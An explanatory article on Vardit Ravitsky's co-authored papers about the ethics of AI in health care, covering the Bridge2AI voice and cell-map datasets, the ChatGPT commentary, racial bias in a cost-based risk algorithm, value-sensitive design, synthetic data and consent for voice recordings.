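# Vardit Ravitsky's co-authored papers on the ethics of AI in health care

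## Which papers did Ravitsky write on AI in health care, and with whom?

Vardit Ravitsky is a bioethicist and the president and chief executive of the Hastings Center for Bioethics, an independent research institute in Garrison, New York. Since 2023 she has published joint papers on artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, many of them with Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, a bioethicist at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia. The papers concern what is ethically new about medical AI, how researchers should gather the health data that go into it, and what would justify patients' trust in it. A few contribute to a debate that extends well beyond medicine, about whether warnings that AI could wipe out humanity draw attention away from the harm AI does now.

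Ravitsky's older field is genetics and reproduction. She teaches part-time at Harvard Medical School. According to her profile there, *Vardit Ravitsky, PhD*, she earned her doctorate at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, held a bioethics fellowship at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), taught at the University of Pennsylvania and became a full professor at the University of Montreal. She is also a past president of the International Association of Bioethics. She has published more than 200 articles and commentaries, so the AI papers are a small part of her work.

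### Bridge2AI

Her AI papers came soon after the start of Bridge2AI, a program that the NIH began in 2022 to build health datasets for use in AI. The AI systems in question learn patterns from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by programmers, and good examples are scarce in medicine. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (Clayton, Rose and colleagues, 2025) describes the four datasets that the NIH paid for: voice recordings, maps of human cells, hospital data on acute and critical illness, and data on type 2 diabetes with many images of the retina. The teams collect the data for other researchers to use later, without a particular hypothesis in mind, so it is hard to predict what those researchers will need or do.

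The NIH wanted the datasets to be "ethically sourced". Nebeker, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethical sourcing in the context of health data supply chain management* that nobody had defined the phrase when the program started, so the teams had to work out its meaning while they were already collecting data.

Ravitsky works on ethics in two of the four projects. The Hastings Center's *Ethics of AI in Health and Biomedical Research* lists her as co-principal investigator of Cell Maps for AI and as the center's lead on Voice as a Biomarker of Health.

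The voice project grew out of an observation by Yael Bensoussan, an ear, nose and throat specialist in Florida, that she can often guess a patient's disease from the sound of their speech. Her team records volunteers at several institutions and links the recordings to their health data so that others can build voice AI, which in these papers means AI that analyses a person's voice for signs of disease. The project covers voice disorders, children's diseases, and neurological, psychiatric and respiratory diseases.

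Cell Maps is closer to Ravitsky's old field. Many AI models predict a person's traits from genes without any account of how one leads to the other, and the project's scientists are mapping the structure and function of human cells to provide that account. Its ethical starting point is also quite different from that of the voice project, where people consent before giving their voices to Bridge2AI. Clayton and colleagues explain that US rules require neither consent nor ethics board review for Cell Maps, because its cell lines are decades old and carry no donors' names. Anyone may download the data.

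Two terms recur when these teams discuss their data. Representativeness is how well a dataset reflects the people on whom clinicians will use the tool. If nearly all the recordings came from native speakers of American English, a voice tool might mistake a foreign accent for a symptom, so Bensoussan's team set quotas for accent as well as for race and ethnicity. Algorithmic bias is systematic error in an AI system that disadvantages a group of people. Unrepresentative data can cause it, but so can the design of the algorithm. Nebeker and colleagues describe a widely used American algorithm that underestimated the health needs of African American patients. Researchers found that the error arose because the algorithm used the cost of a patient's treatment as a proxy for medical need, so adding more Black patients to the data would not by itself have corrected it.

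### The papers

The first two papers appeared in 2023 in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, which prints long articles together with short replies called open peer commentaries. In *Individuals and (Synthetic) Data Points*, Bélisle-Pipon, Ravitsky and Bensoussan (2023) replied to an article by Cho and Martinez-Martin on where medical AI gets its data. They wrote about synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble real ones, and proposed using value-sensitive design, a method of identifying the values of the people a technology affects and building those values into the technology.

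In *Generative AI, Specific Moral Values* (2023), Victor, Bélisle-Pipon and Ravitsky then replied to an article on ChatGPT by the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen. ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The three argued that generative AI raises new ethical problems because it can serve many purposes. They also cited *What makes artificial intelligence exceptional in health technology assessment?* (2021), by Bélisle-Pipon, Couture, Roy, Ganache, Goetghebeur and Cohen. Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal evaluation of a drug, device or program to decide whether a health system should adopt or pay for it. Ravitsky had no part in the 2021 paper, but its thesis can be mistaken for hers because Bélisle-Pipon carried it into their joint work.

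Ravitsky co-wrote four more papers in 2024. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues objected to the prominence of existential risk (X-Risk), the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Bélisle-Pipon, Powell and colleagues reported a survey of people with an interest in voice AI in *Stakeholder perspectives on ethical and trustworthy voice AI in health care*. In *Early AI Lifecycle Co-Reasoning*, Pacia, Ravitsky and colleagues wrote about bringing ethics into the team science of an AI project early on. Collins, Belisle-Pipon and colleagues applied the same idea over a longer period, through an AI tool's testing, use and improvement, in *Addressing ethical issues in healthcare artificial intelligence using a lifecycle-informed process*.

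The latest is *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, a review of research on voice data that Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues published in February 2026.

| Year | Paper | Co-authors after the lead | Kind | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues | Ravitsky, Bensoussan | Peer commentary, 4 pages | How can value-sensitive design guide the use of synthetic health data? |
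| 2023 | Victor and colleagues | Bélisle-Pipon, Ravitsky | Peer commentary, 4 pages | Does ChatGPT raise problems that single-purpose medical AI does not? |
| 2024 | Jecker and colleagues | Atuire, Bélisle-Pipon, Ravitsky, Ho | Full argumentative article | Does talk of extinction divert attention from present harms? |
| 2024 | Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues | Powell, English, Malo, Ravitsky, Bensoussan | Survey, 27 people | What do people around voice AI think would make it ethical and trustworthy? |
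| 2024 | Pacia and colleagues | Ravitsky, Hansen, Lundberg, Schulz, Bélisle-Pipon | Short article, 3 pages | How can ethicists and scientists reason together early in a project? |
| 2024 | Collins and colleagues | 15 others, among them Bélisle-Pipon and Ravitsky | Journal article | Which ethical issues arise at which stage of an AI tool's life? |
| 2026 | Malo and colleagues | Bouhouita-Guermech, Gallois, Ravitsky, Bélisle-Pipon | Scoping review, 65 articles | What ethical, legal and social problems come with voice data? |

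### How much weight each kind of paper can bear

A peer commentary joins a discussion that somebody else started. Four pages leave room for a position and an example or two, but little room to answer objections. The ChatGPT commentary also relies on a literature review that was unfinished when the commentary appeared. Victor and colleagues took from that review their list of the values that writers on medical AI discuss most and least. Victor, Barbu and Bélisle-Pipon posted the full review seven months later, in May 2024, and Ravitsky is not one of its authors.

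The voice survey provides new data, but very little. All 27 respondents had attended the 2023 Voice AI Symposium, which the Bridge2AI voice consortium organised. They included clinicians, scholars, patients, trainees and policy-makers, so each group can have had only a few people, and each respondent accounts for nearly four percentage points. A survey like this is useful for collecting concerns and trying out a definition, but it cannot show what patients in general want.

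Meeting summaries are even weaker evidence of what an author believes. *Workshop summaries from the 2024 voice AI symposium* (Bahr, Anibal and colleagues, 2024) lists Ravitsky among more than two dozen authors, and *Interactive Panel Summaries of the 2024 Voice AI Symposium* (Bélisle-Pipon, Anibal and colleagues, 2025) lists her among more than thirty. The organisers recorded the panel sessions, transcribed them with an AI tool and condensed the transcripts with ChatGPT, and the authors then checked and edited the result. A sentence in such a summary may come from one panelist's remark that other authors disagree with. The summaries are good evidence of what people in the field were discussing in 2024.

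Malo and colleagues wrote a scoping review, which maps published work on a topic without grading its quality. They searched four databases, followed up the references and ended with 65 articles, 34 of which were themselves reviews. They say that many of these articles treat ethics briefly or speculatively, and that their own method gives limited support to policy recommendations. Counts in a review of this kind measure how often authors mention a danger, not how often patients encounter it. The last search was in April 2024, almost two years before publication, so the review leaves out a period in which AI changed a great deal.

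*AI and the falling sky* makes the most developed argument of the series. It is seven pages long, went through external review, and answers several replies that opponents might make. Its argument is philosophical, and its facts come from other people's surveys and reports. The same five authors also wrote two short companion pieces that add to the debate but contain no new data: a blog post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), and a two-page comment, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024). The Hastings Center lists the blog post under the name of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, so a reader could mistake it for a second peer-reviewed article.

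### What the author lists show

Ravitsky is not the first author of any of the seven papers in the table. In the health sciences, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work. She is the second author of two, the commentary on synthetic data and the article with Pacia, and the last of three authors on the ChatGPT commentary. Bélisle-Pipon is an author of all seven, so an idea that recurs in them, such as the appeal to value-sensitive design, may just as easily be his as hers.

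Co-authoring these papers shows at least that Ravitsky was willing to stand behind their main claims in public. The evidence of her views is stronger than usual for the X-Risk article, because the journal printed a statement of what each author did. According to the statement, Ravitsky contributed substantially to the conception and analysis, took part in "drafting or revising it critically", and approved the final version. The same wording is used for the other four authors, but only Jecker is also guarantor, the author who answers for the whole article. The position is therefore Ravitsky's as well as Jecker's, though the word "or" leaves open whether she wrote any given paragraph. The article also shows that her interest in AI extends beyond her grants, since its authors declared no specific funding for it.

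The methods section of the voice review gives the initials of the people who screened and coded the articles, and of Bélisle-Pipon, who guided them, but not Ravitsky's. She may well have helped to plan or revise the paper, but other people sorted the literature.

Ravitsky's part in two consortium papers is less certain. *Low Risk, High Happiness* (Gallois, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2025) reviews what voice start-ups declare about their ethical and legal practices, and *Voice is the New Blood* (Blatter, Gallois and colleagues) analyses the language of such companies' websites. Library records for both include Ravitsky, but in the record for the website study her name comes in a block of ten after the last individual author. The block opens with Bensoussan, who has already appeared once, and the same ten people are in the record for the other study. They are most likely the members of the Bridge2AI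 voice consortium, whom cataloguers have added to the list of authors, so it would be wrong to quote either study as Ravitsky's opinion.

The Hastings Center's web page can mislead in a similar way because it lists AI articles by all the center's scholars. Ravitsky also did not co-write every paper on Bridge2AI ethics. Bélisle-Pipon co-wrote the 2025 papers by Clayton and colleagues and by Nebeker and colleagues without her.

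Ravitsky gave her views without co-authors in *Building a Bridge2AI*, an interview from the program's first months that Bandura and Fox-Smith published in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*. She was worried about consent, because research of this kind may uncover new ways of identifying people, and then "maybe our promises to keep things confidential will not be maintained". Geneticists who store DNA face much the same difficulty. She was also hopeful that cheap, standardised diagnostic tools could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but she feared that the public would reject useful technology, as some people had rejected vaccines, if researchers failed to explain why it was reliable. The interview predates all seven papers, so these concerns did not come from writing them.

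Ravitsky also sat on the steering committee for the National Academy of Medicine's AI Code of Conduct. The Academy, which advises the United States on health, released the code in 2025. The Hastings Center describes it as a guiding framework meant to ensure that AI in health care and biomedical research performs accurately, safely, reliably and ethically, "in the service of better health for all". The Academy has no power to regulate, so hospitals and companies choose whether to adopt the code. As a committee member, Ravitsky had a say in a document intended for a far wider audience than a journal commentary, but a committee's text is poor evidence of what any one member would have written.

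## What is ethically new about AI in medicine?

Whether medical AI raises new moral problems depends partly on what one compares it with. A program that keeps learning from its patients looks very strange next to a drug, but a chatbot looks much less strange next to the software hospitals already use. The 2021 review of AI in health technology assessment (HTA) contrasts AI with drugs and devices, while Ravitsky's 2023 paper on ChatGPT contrasts a general-purpose chatbot with medical AI built for one task.

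### AI compared with drugs and devices

For *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021) searched five databases for articles from 2016 to 2020 on AI, technology assessment, and ethics, law or policy. They found 366, kept 29, and added 17 by following up references. Of these 46 articles, 28 discussed what sets AI apart from other health technologies.

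One reason AI raised new ethical questions in medicine was that AI tools can change after a hospital has bought them. A drug has a fixed formula, and a company that alters it often needs new approval. An "unlocked" AI tool keeps learning from the data it processes, so it may start giving different answers without its users noticing, and somebody has to keep checking that it is safe. Developers can lock a tool so that the same data always produce the same result, and most AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by then were locked. But locked tools go out of date as medical knowledge advances, and a poor hospital may keep using an old version because it cannot afford the update.

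The reviewed authors also worried about how far an error could spread. Suppose doctors in one health system habitually enter the billing codes that pay best. An AI tool trained on their records would treat those codes as normal practice and recommend the same expensive procedures elsewhere. An insurer might then refuse to pay for anything the tool had not recommended.

Other reasons have more to do with people and institutions. Clinicians may assume that a computer's answer is better than a human's, a tendency known as automation bias. Patients who resemble those in the historical data stand to benefit most. AI tools also perform less predictably than drugs and devices outside the test setting, which makes it hard for an agency to decide whether to approve an AI tool.

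No author in the sample argued that AI was unexceptional. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues were wary of reading much into that, because AI was much hyped and a scholar gains little by publishing an article that says a technology is nothing new. They noted that people had once treated genetics and nanotechnology as exceptional too. They even wondered whether health care, rather than AI, was exceptional, because AI developers had probably never encountered such a heavily regulated sector. Their search terms are another reason for caution, because a search for articles on ethics and law tends to find authors who see a problem. All the articles also predate ChatGPT.

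An assessment agency can address what is unusual about AI without deciding whether AI is exceptional. INESSS, the agency that evaluates health technologies for Quebec, published a guide in June 2026, *Assessing the Value of Digital Technologies in Health and Social Services*. Its lead authors, Mailhot and Plamondon (2026), start from the principles that INESSS applies to every other treatment or service, then add questions for digital tools, including how often a tool produces hallucinations (false information from generative AI), whether its results stay stable after updates, and whether a professional can override its recommendation. They also warn that a new version may differ so much from the one in the published studies that it amounts to another product. Isabelle Ganache, who co-wrote the 2021 review, was one of the project's directors, and several concerns raised in the review are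 now ordinary items on the guide's checklist.

The guide describes a hypothetical AI tool that uses sound and images to screen for a common chronic disease. It outperformed the usual tests in controlled studies, but nobody knows how well it works in ordinary clinics. Its developers trained it mainly on data from white people, and false alarms may send healthy people for further tests. An assessor can list these points because the tool has only one use.

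### Cohen's article and the reply

Although ChatGPT is not designed for a single task, Cohen (2023) argued in *What Should ChatGPT Mean for Bioethics?* that bioethicists already had a good starting point for most of the issues it raises. Cohen also co-authored the 2021 review, but his position is compatible with the review's because he compares ChatGPT with existing medical AI. Both kinds of AI raise questions about who owns the data, whether people agreed to their use, whom they represent, and privacy. He called a few other issues "new-ish", meaning that they may not be truly new but matter much more for ChatGPT. They include a patient's right to know that they are dealing with an AI, medical deepfakes, the power of the few companies that own the largest models, and damage to the environment. He also saw a chance for patients to become better informed.

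BioEdge's *What will ChatGPT mean for bioethics?*, a short summary of the article, gives one of Cohen's examples of a familiar problem in a different form. While a search engine offers a list of links, ChatGPT first gives a single answer, which Cohen sees as "a claim of a single truth".

Victor, Bélisle-Pipon and Ravitsky replied that Cohen had said too little about explanation and responsibility, and that ChatGPT's general design creates new challenges. They compared ChatGPT to a Swiss Army knife, which almost anyone can use for almost anything, though a specialised tool does each job better.

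Privacy is one of their examples. The developers of a hospital tool know from the start that strict rules on health data will apply, so they can build it to comply. ChatGPT's developers built it for the general public. The three authors see a new ethical and technical question in how a product like that can meet medical standards of privacy.

Transparency means that people can understand how a system works, and it is harder to set a standard for it when a model has many uses. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for a recipe hardly needs to know how it chose the ingredients, but somebody who asks for a diagnosis may need to know a great deal about how it reached its answer. A single standard for the model will therefore be too strict for recipes or too lax for diagnoses.

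The authors say that patients and doctors need to know that ChatGPT is medically accurate, and that people may come to trust it in medicine simply because they use it for other things. If so, they could easily trust it too much, since a model that writes good emails may still get a dose wrong.

Their most serious case concerns responsibility. If ChatGPT gives medical advice and somebody dies, the blame might fall on the patient, the clinician, the developer or the hospital that adopted it. The authors fear that developers will take less care if nobody knows who is accountable. They could have made more of the fact that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool. A chatbot company can say that asking for medical advice was the user's idea, whereas a company that sells a cancer detector cannot deny that the product was meant for that use.

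The paper also names four values that writers on medical AI seldom discuss and that could inform value-sensitive design. It describes each in only a few words, so an example may help. Suppose a chatbot advises a doctor not to order a scan.

- Causability means that the system can explain the reasoning behind its advice.
- Certifiability means that somebody can verify the algorithm and its output.
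- Contestability means that the doctor or patient can challenge the advice.
- Compatibility means that the system's judgment fits human logic and reasoning.

Compatibility is the most doubtful requirement of the four. A tool might outperform doctors because it picks up patterns they do not use, and the paper leaves open whether accuracy or compatibility should then take priority. The INESSS guide covers some of the same issues in plainer words, with questions about whether the tool's results can be explained clearly and whether staff may overrule it.

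### An algorithm that mistook cost for need

The paper's argument about bias depends on an example that Cohen had used, the American algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Health systems used the algorithm's risk scores to choose patients for a program of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

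The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They asked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. In symbols, a score *R* is unbiased with respect to an outcome *Y* if

E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black],

that is, if Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average.

The algorithm nearly passed when *Y* was the cost of care. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the algorithm failed when *Y* was health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8.

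The developers had left race out of the data, but the algorithm still put Black patients at a disadvantage because it used cost as a proxy for need. Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty can keep even insured people from seeing a doctor, and discrimination and distrust may also contribute to the gap. Predicting cost correctly therefore meant underestimating how much care Black patients needed. The researchers simulated a fairer algorithm by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

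They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
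| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group, and the model became only somewhat worse at identifying high-cost patients. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Having the model predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

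### Why the same fault is harder to find in a large model

Victor and colleagues write that researchers could pinpoint the parameter behind this bias, and that ChatGPT's billion or more parameters make the task much harder. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The conclusion is right, but the explanation is slightly off, because cost was the label the algorithm was trained to predict, and people had chosen it before training began. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. They did not need to inspect individual parameters, so the same test would have exposed the same fault in an algorithm with a billion of them.

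A general language model poses a greater difficulty because it has no such label. Its developers train it largely to predict text, and then to give answers that people rate highly or that score well on other tests. They never have to specify what counts as medical need. If the model recommended less care for Black patients, the cause might lie in old textbooks, clinical notes, the later training, or a mixture of these, so nobody could correct it by replacing one column of data.

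A hospital could still detect the bias by having a chatbot score the same patients and comparing the scores with their later health, as the 2019 study did. But the result would hold only for that task and that version of the model. The hospital would need another test before using the chatbot to sort emergency patients, and another before letting it draft treatment plans.

Skorburg, Kupferschmidt and Taylor (2023), who also replied to Cohen, warn of an "illusion of explanation" in *"Large Language Models" Do Much More than Just Language*. A clinician can ask in plain language why a model chose a treatment, but the fluent answer may itself be a hallucination. They also describe how bias could become harder to trace when developers use one model's captions for medical images to train the next, since errors may grow with each round. Researchers can explain some of the internal workings of large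 models, but they cannot yet reliably trace any given piece of medical advice back to its causes.

### Are general models worse at medicine?

Later tests count against the Swiss Army knife comparison. In December 2025 Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants made for clinicians, on 1,000 items, and the general models did better (*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*). The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine* with newer models, and the general ones did better in all three areas tested, according to *Medicine*, a report by the technology news site heise. The tests may have favoured the general models. In *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, the market research company EMARKETER notes that these models are trained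 on public data that include medical exams, and that OpenAI created HealthBench, one of the tests.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Jena and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to daily practice. It combined 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence with 187 from HealthBench, and 149 practising physicians compared the answers without knowing which system had written them. This time OpenEvidence beat the general models on every dimension, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post about the conflicting results. But the doctors who asked the 620 questions had already chosen OpenEvidence, and may have asked the sort of question it handles well.

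General models are therefore at least competitive at answering clinical questions. Neither study tests the 2023 claim exactly, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate cover all of medicine, while Victor and colleagues had single-task tools in mind. Even for those tools, the claim was doubtful when they made it. In the same issue of the journal, Skorburg and colleagues cite a model that was trained on more than a million medical images of many kinds and outlined structures in scans better than some specialist models.

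The ethical argument doesn't need the assumption, and is probably stronger without it. If general models were bad at medicine, doctors would have a good reason to avoid them, and the problems described in the reply would affect fewer patients. EMARKETER cites a March 2026 report by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which 74% of physicians used AI daily. The comparisons also show the problem with updates that the 2021 review described. Between December 2025 and June 2026, researchers tested GPT-5, then GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.5, so a doctor who reads an evaluation may already be using a different model.

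### A new problem or a harder old one?

Most of the reply's cases are harder forms of old problems. A patient who misses care because of race suffers the same wrong whether the cause is a cost formula or a chatbot. Cohen could accept nearly all of the cases, since he says that familiar issues look somewhat different with ChatGPT.

Generality is more plausibly a new problem for oversight, because regulators usually begin with what a product is for. Mailhot and Plamondon explain that Health Canada treats software as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. A chatbot sold for general use could fall outside that definition even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. An agency that wanted to assess it anyway would have to decide which of its many uses to test. A single fault in the model might also affect many of those uses at once, which is less likely with separate tools.

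Doctors often prescribe drugs for uses that regulators never approved, so medicine has some experience with unapproved uses. But these drugs have usually passed trials for at least one condition, and their formulas stay the same, whereas a general chatbot may have no approved medical use and its maker can change it at any time.

Victor and colleagues concede that speculation can answer only some questions, and they call for research on how such models work in real use. The comparisons of 2025 and 2026 provide only part of that research, because they measured the quality of answers but did not track patient outcomes.

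## How can ethics be built into health data and AI tools from the start?

When an AI tool serves some patients badly, the cause may be a choice its developers made years before the hospital discovered the problem, such as whose data to collect. Ravitsky and her co-authors want ethicists to join a project while developers are still making such choices. They recommend value-sensitive design in both of their 2023 commentaries.

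### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman, an information scientist, began developing value sensitive design in the 1990s. A team using it moves back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical work as the design changes. Suppose a company is building a phone app that checks people's voices for signs of Parkinson's disease.

In the conceptual work, the team lists the people the app will affect and decides what is at stake for them. Patients and neurologists will use the app, but it may also pick up the voice of a husband in the next room. The team also has to define its values, because "privacy" could mean that nobody hears the recording, or only that nobody can tell whose voice it is.

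In the empirical work, the team asks these people questions and watches them use early versions. It might learn that patients don't mind researchers hearing them but fear an employer seeing the result.

In the technical work, the team examines how each design choice affects the values it has identified. For example, the app could analyse the sound on the phone and send the clinic only a score. That protects privacy, but nobody has a recording to check if the score is wrong. Someone has to decide whether privacy or the ability to check the score matters more. The method doesn't settle this, but it makes the team face the conflict early, while the design is still easy to change.

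The Bridge2AI ethics group used the conceptual part to work out what "ethically sourced" data might mean. Nebeker and colleagues traced the phrase to business, where it grew out of campaigns against child labour and sweatshops, and then treated a health database as a supply chain. They went through the steps from planning and sourcing to quality control and distribution, and listed the people involved, the values at stake and the likely conflicts. For instance, a sponsor may want the data released quickly when careful handling takes time. They advise the sponsor to be open about why it favours speed and to check whether privacy is at risk. The advice is sensible, but a sponsor could follow it and still choose speed.

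Ravitsky and her co-authors concede that the analogy is imperfect, because a shirt wears out while a health record can be copied and reused indefinitely. They also warn of "ethics washing", in which an organisation adopts the language of ethics but changes nothing.

### Synthetic data

*Individuals and (Synthetic) Data Points* concerns medicine's move from studying individuals towards studying data points, some of them computer-generated. The commentary's subtitle refers to such changes in how people come to know things as "epistemic transitions". Bélisle-Pipon, Ravitsky and Bensoussan wanted to use value-sensitive design to get people to deliberate about the change.

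Synthetic records are attractive because they can fill gaps in a dataset, but a small invented example shows how little they may add. Suppose researchers have recorded 1,000 people with the same disease, of whom 980 are native speakers of English and 20 are not. Of these 20, 14 are hoarse, or 70%. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* people is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which comes to about 10 percentage points here. The true rate of hoarseness among non-native speakers with the disease could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

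The researchers now have a program learn from the 20 recordings and generate 960 more, of which 672 are hoarse. This balances the dataset at 980 records per group, and 70% of the non-native group are still hoarse. With *n* = 980 in the formula, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and the rate seems to lie between 67% and 73%. But the researchers haven't recorded any more patients. If the true rate is 50%, the synthetic records have only made the wrong estimate look more certain. And if all 20 speakers grew up speaking Spanish, the 960 new records contain no information about people who grew up speaking Vietnamese.

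Balancing can still be useful. A model trained on the original data could do badly on the 20 recordings and lose little accuracy overall, whereas the extra records make those errors count for more in training. Counting each real recording 49 times would have much the same effect. A generator can add new information if its developers trained it on other recordings of accented speech, but that information comes from those speakers, so the team should ask how their recordings were obtained.

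In the same issue, Benjamin Collins and Nora Jones titled their commentary *Digital Simulacra: Circumventing Diversity and Inclusion*. Circumventing them is understandably tempting because generating 960 records costs far less than recruiting 960 people.

Researchers also use synthetic data to protect privacy, with partial success. Clayton and colleagues cite research on membership inference attacks, which can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data, even when the attacker sees only synthetic records. Bradley Malin, a privacy researcher and co-author of Clayton's paper, spoke at the 2025 Voice AI Symposium on what synthetic data can and cannot do for voice privacy. According to *Translating AI research into reality* (Salvi Cruz, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026), speakers there considered synthetic data necessary but insufficient.

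### Recording voices

In their summary of the 2024 workshops, Bahr and colleagues describe how the Bridge2AI voice project gives every participant a core set of tasks and adds others according to their illness. People with respiratory disease cough and breathe for the recording. Those with neurological disease retell the story of Cinderella and take the Stroop test, in which they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People with mood disorders fill in questionnaires about their feelings and speak freely, and those with voice disorders rate how severe their problem is. The summary credits this account to Ravitsky, but it is a clinician's material and overlaps with the next talk, by the speech scientist Maria Powell, so ChatGPT may have combined two speakers' talks.

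Language affects some of these tasks more than others. Someone who retells Cinderella haltingly may have dementia, or may have learned English at forty or never heard the story as a child. Dale Joachim of Sonde Health suggested at the symposium that researchers concentrate on phonation, the production of vocal sound, because language and culture should affect it less. Recording only a long "ah" would treat languages more equally, but it would leave out useful information about word choice. Salvi Cruz and colleagues describe a study of more than 4,000 recordings in which the variety of a person's vocabulary was one of the features associated with changes in parts of the brain involved in memory.

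Bob MacDonald of Google defended starting with English and then expanding to languages such as Spanish and Hindi. He acknowledged that leaving languages out could worsen health disparities. Speakers of the later languages will have to wait for a tool, or use one that nobody has tested on them.

Age and disability can cause problems even before a voice recording starts. Alexandros Sigaras, who led the team that built the recording software, said about 80% of participants at first had difficulty finding and pressing the record button. A study that dropped these people would lose many of the patients it most needed. People with Alzheimer's disease often need somebody else to consent for them. Healthy voices also change with age, so a model trained mostly on younger people may mistake normal aging in a voice for illness.

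Bensoussan's team adopted quotas for accent and race, but these help only if enough people volunteer. Jordan Lerner-Ellis, who works on recruitment in Toronto, reported that even some busy specialist clinics enrolled only one or two people a month. At that rate, a clinic adds at most 24 people a year. Covering five accents, four age groups and two sexes would mean recruiting for 40 combinations, without counting disability or a second illness.

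Older recordings are a poor substitute. North American voice centers record patients every day, but other researchers can make little use of the recordings. *Current Practices in Voice Data Collection and Limitations to Voice AI Research*, a survey of these centers, attributes this partly to the lack of a standard protocol. Bensoussan told the 2024 workshop that even the distance between mouth and microphone matters, and recommended headsets that keep it at about three inches. If patients at one hospital wear headsets and those at another hold a phone, a model may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. A panel at the 2025 symposium discussed 38 public collections of voice data and found significant gaps in the information provided about their speakers and methods.

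### The 2024 survey

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues surveyed 27 people at the 2023 Voice AI Symposium, using rating scales, ranking questions and open-ended questions. They asked which ethical issues deserved priority, what "ethically sourced" voice data might mean, how researchers should use synthetic voices, and what would make voice AI more trustworthy. They describe it as the first published stakeholder survey on voice as a biomarker of health. The answers gave them an initial definition of ethically sourced voice data and a range of views on the other questions.

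Even in a random sample of 27, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The groups within this sample were far too small to show that clinicians and patients disagree.

The Hastings Center's *What Would Make Voice AI in Health Care Ethical and Trustworthy?* quotes the authors' conclusion that responsible voice AI requires transparency, informed consent, privacy protection, fairness, inclusivity and user trust. Fairness and privacy can conflict. To check that a tool is fair, researchers need to know each speaker's accent, race, age and disabilities, but every added detail makes the speaker easier to identify.

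User trust also differs from the other items because it is an attitude, and people can be wrong about what they trust. Whether a system deserves that trust depends on such things as how often it errs, for whom, and who can obtain the recordings. Researchers can survey people to learn what they fear and what evidence they want, but they have to test a tool on people with a Vietnamese accent to learn whether it misses more cases of Parkinson's disease among them.

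Clayton and colleagues note that people generally trust their own clinicians and hospitals with data more than they trust government, insurers or companies. They suggest that a database can gain credibility by highlighting its links to the places where participants receive care. This would probably work, but it would not make the data any safer.

### Consent, privacy and control

At the 2024 workshop, Ravitsky again raised her worry about re-identification, and added that consent can hardly be fully informed when nobody can predict how people will use the data. She also moderated the symposium's panel on trust, which Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues summarised. Some in the audience feared that somebody might clone a participant's voice years after they signed a simple consent form. Others complained that the forms were full of legal language. Opinion was divided on whether people should be paid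 for their data.

Barbara Evans, a law professor on the panel, thought that asking for consent did too little to protect privacy. She wanted to place duties on the organisations that hold data, with technical safeguards, strict contracts and active enforcement. Participants would then not have to foresee every misuse to be safe from it.

Joseph Yracheta of the Native BioData Consortium described a model in which individuals and their tribe both control the data, under the law of the Cheyenne River Lakota Nation. He said that universities and federal funders ignored the legal status of tribes. Individual consent does not resolve this objection, because a study can stigmatise a whole community, including members who never took part. Clayton and colleagues point out that tribes and patients cannot help govern databases kept inside federal agencies, because only federal employees may do so.

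Anita Ho, a bioethicist, worried about companies using data in ways that patients had never agreed to. Under NIH policy, there is little participants can do about this. The agency expects its grantees to share data with qualified commercial and academic researchers, and grantees need its approval even to promise non-profit use in a consent form.

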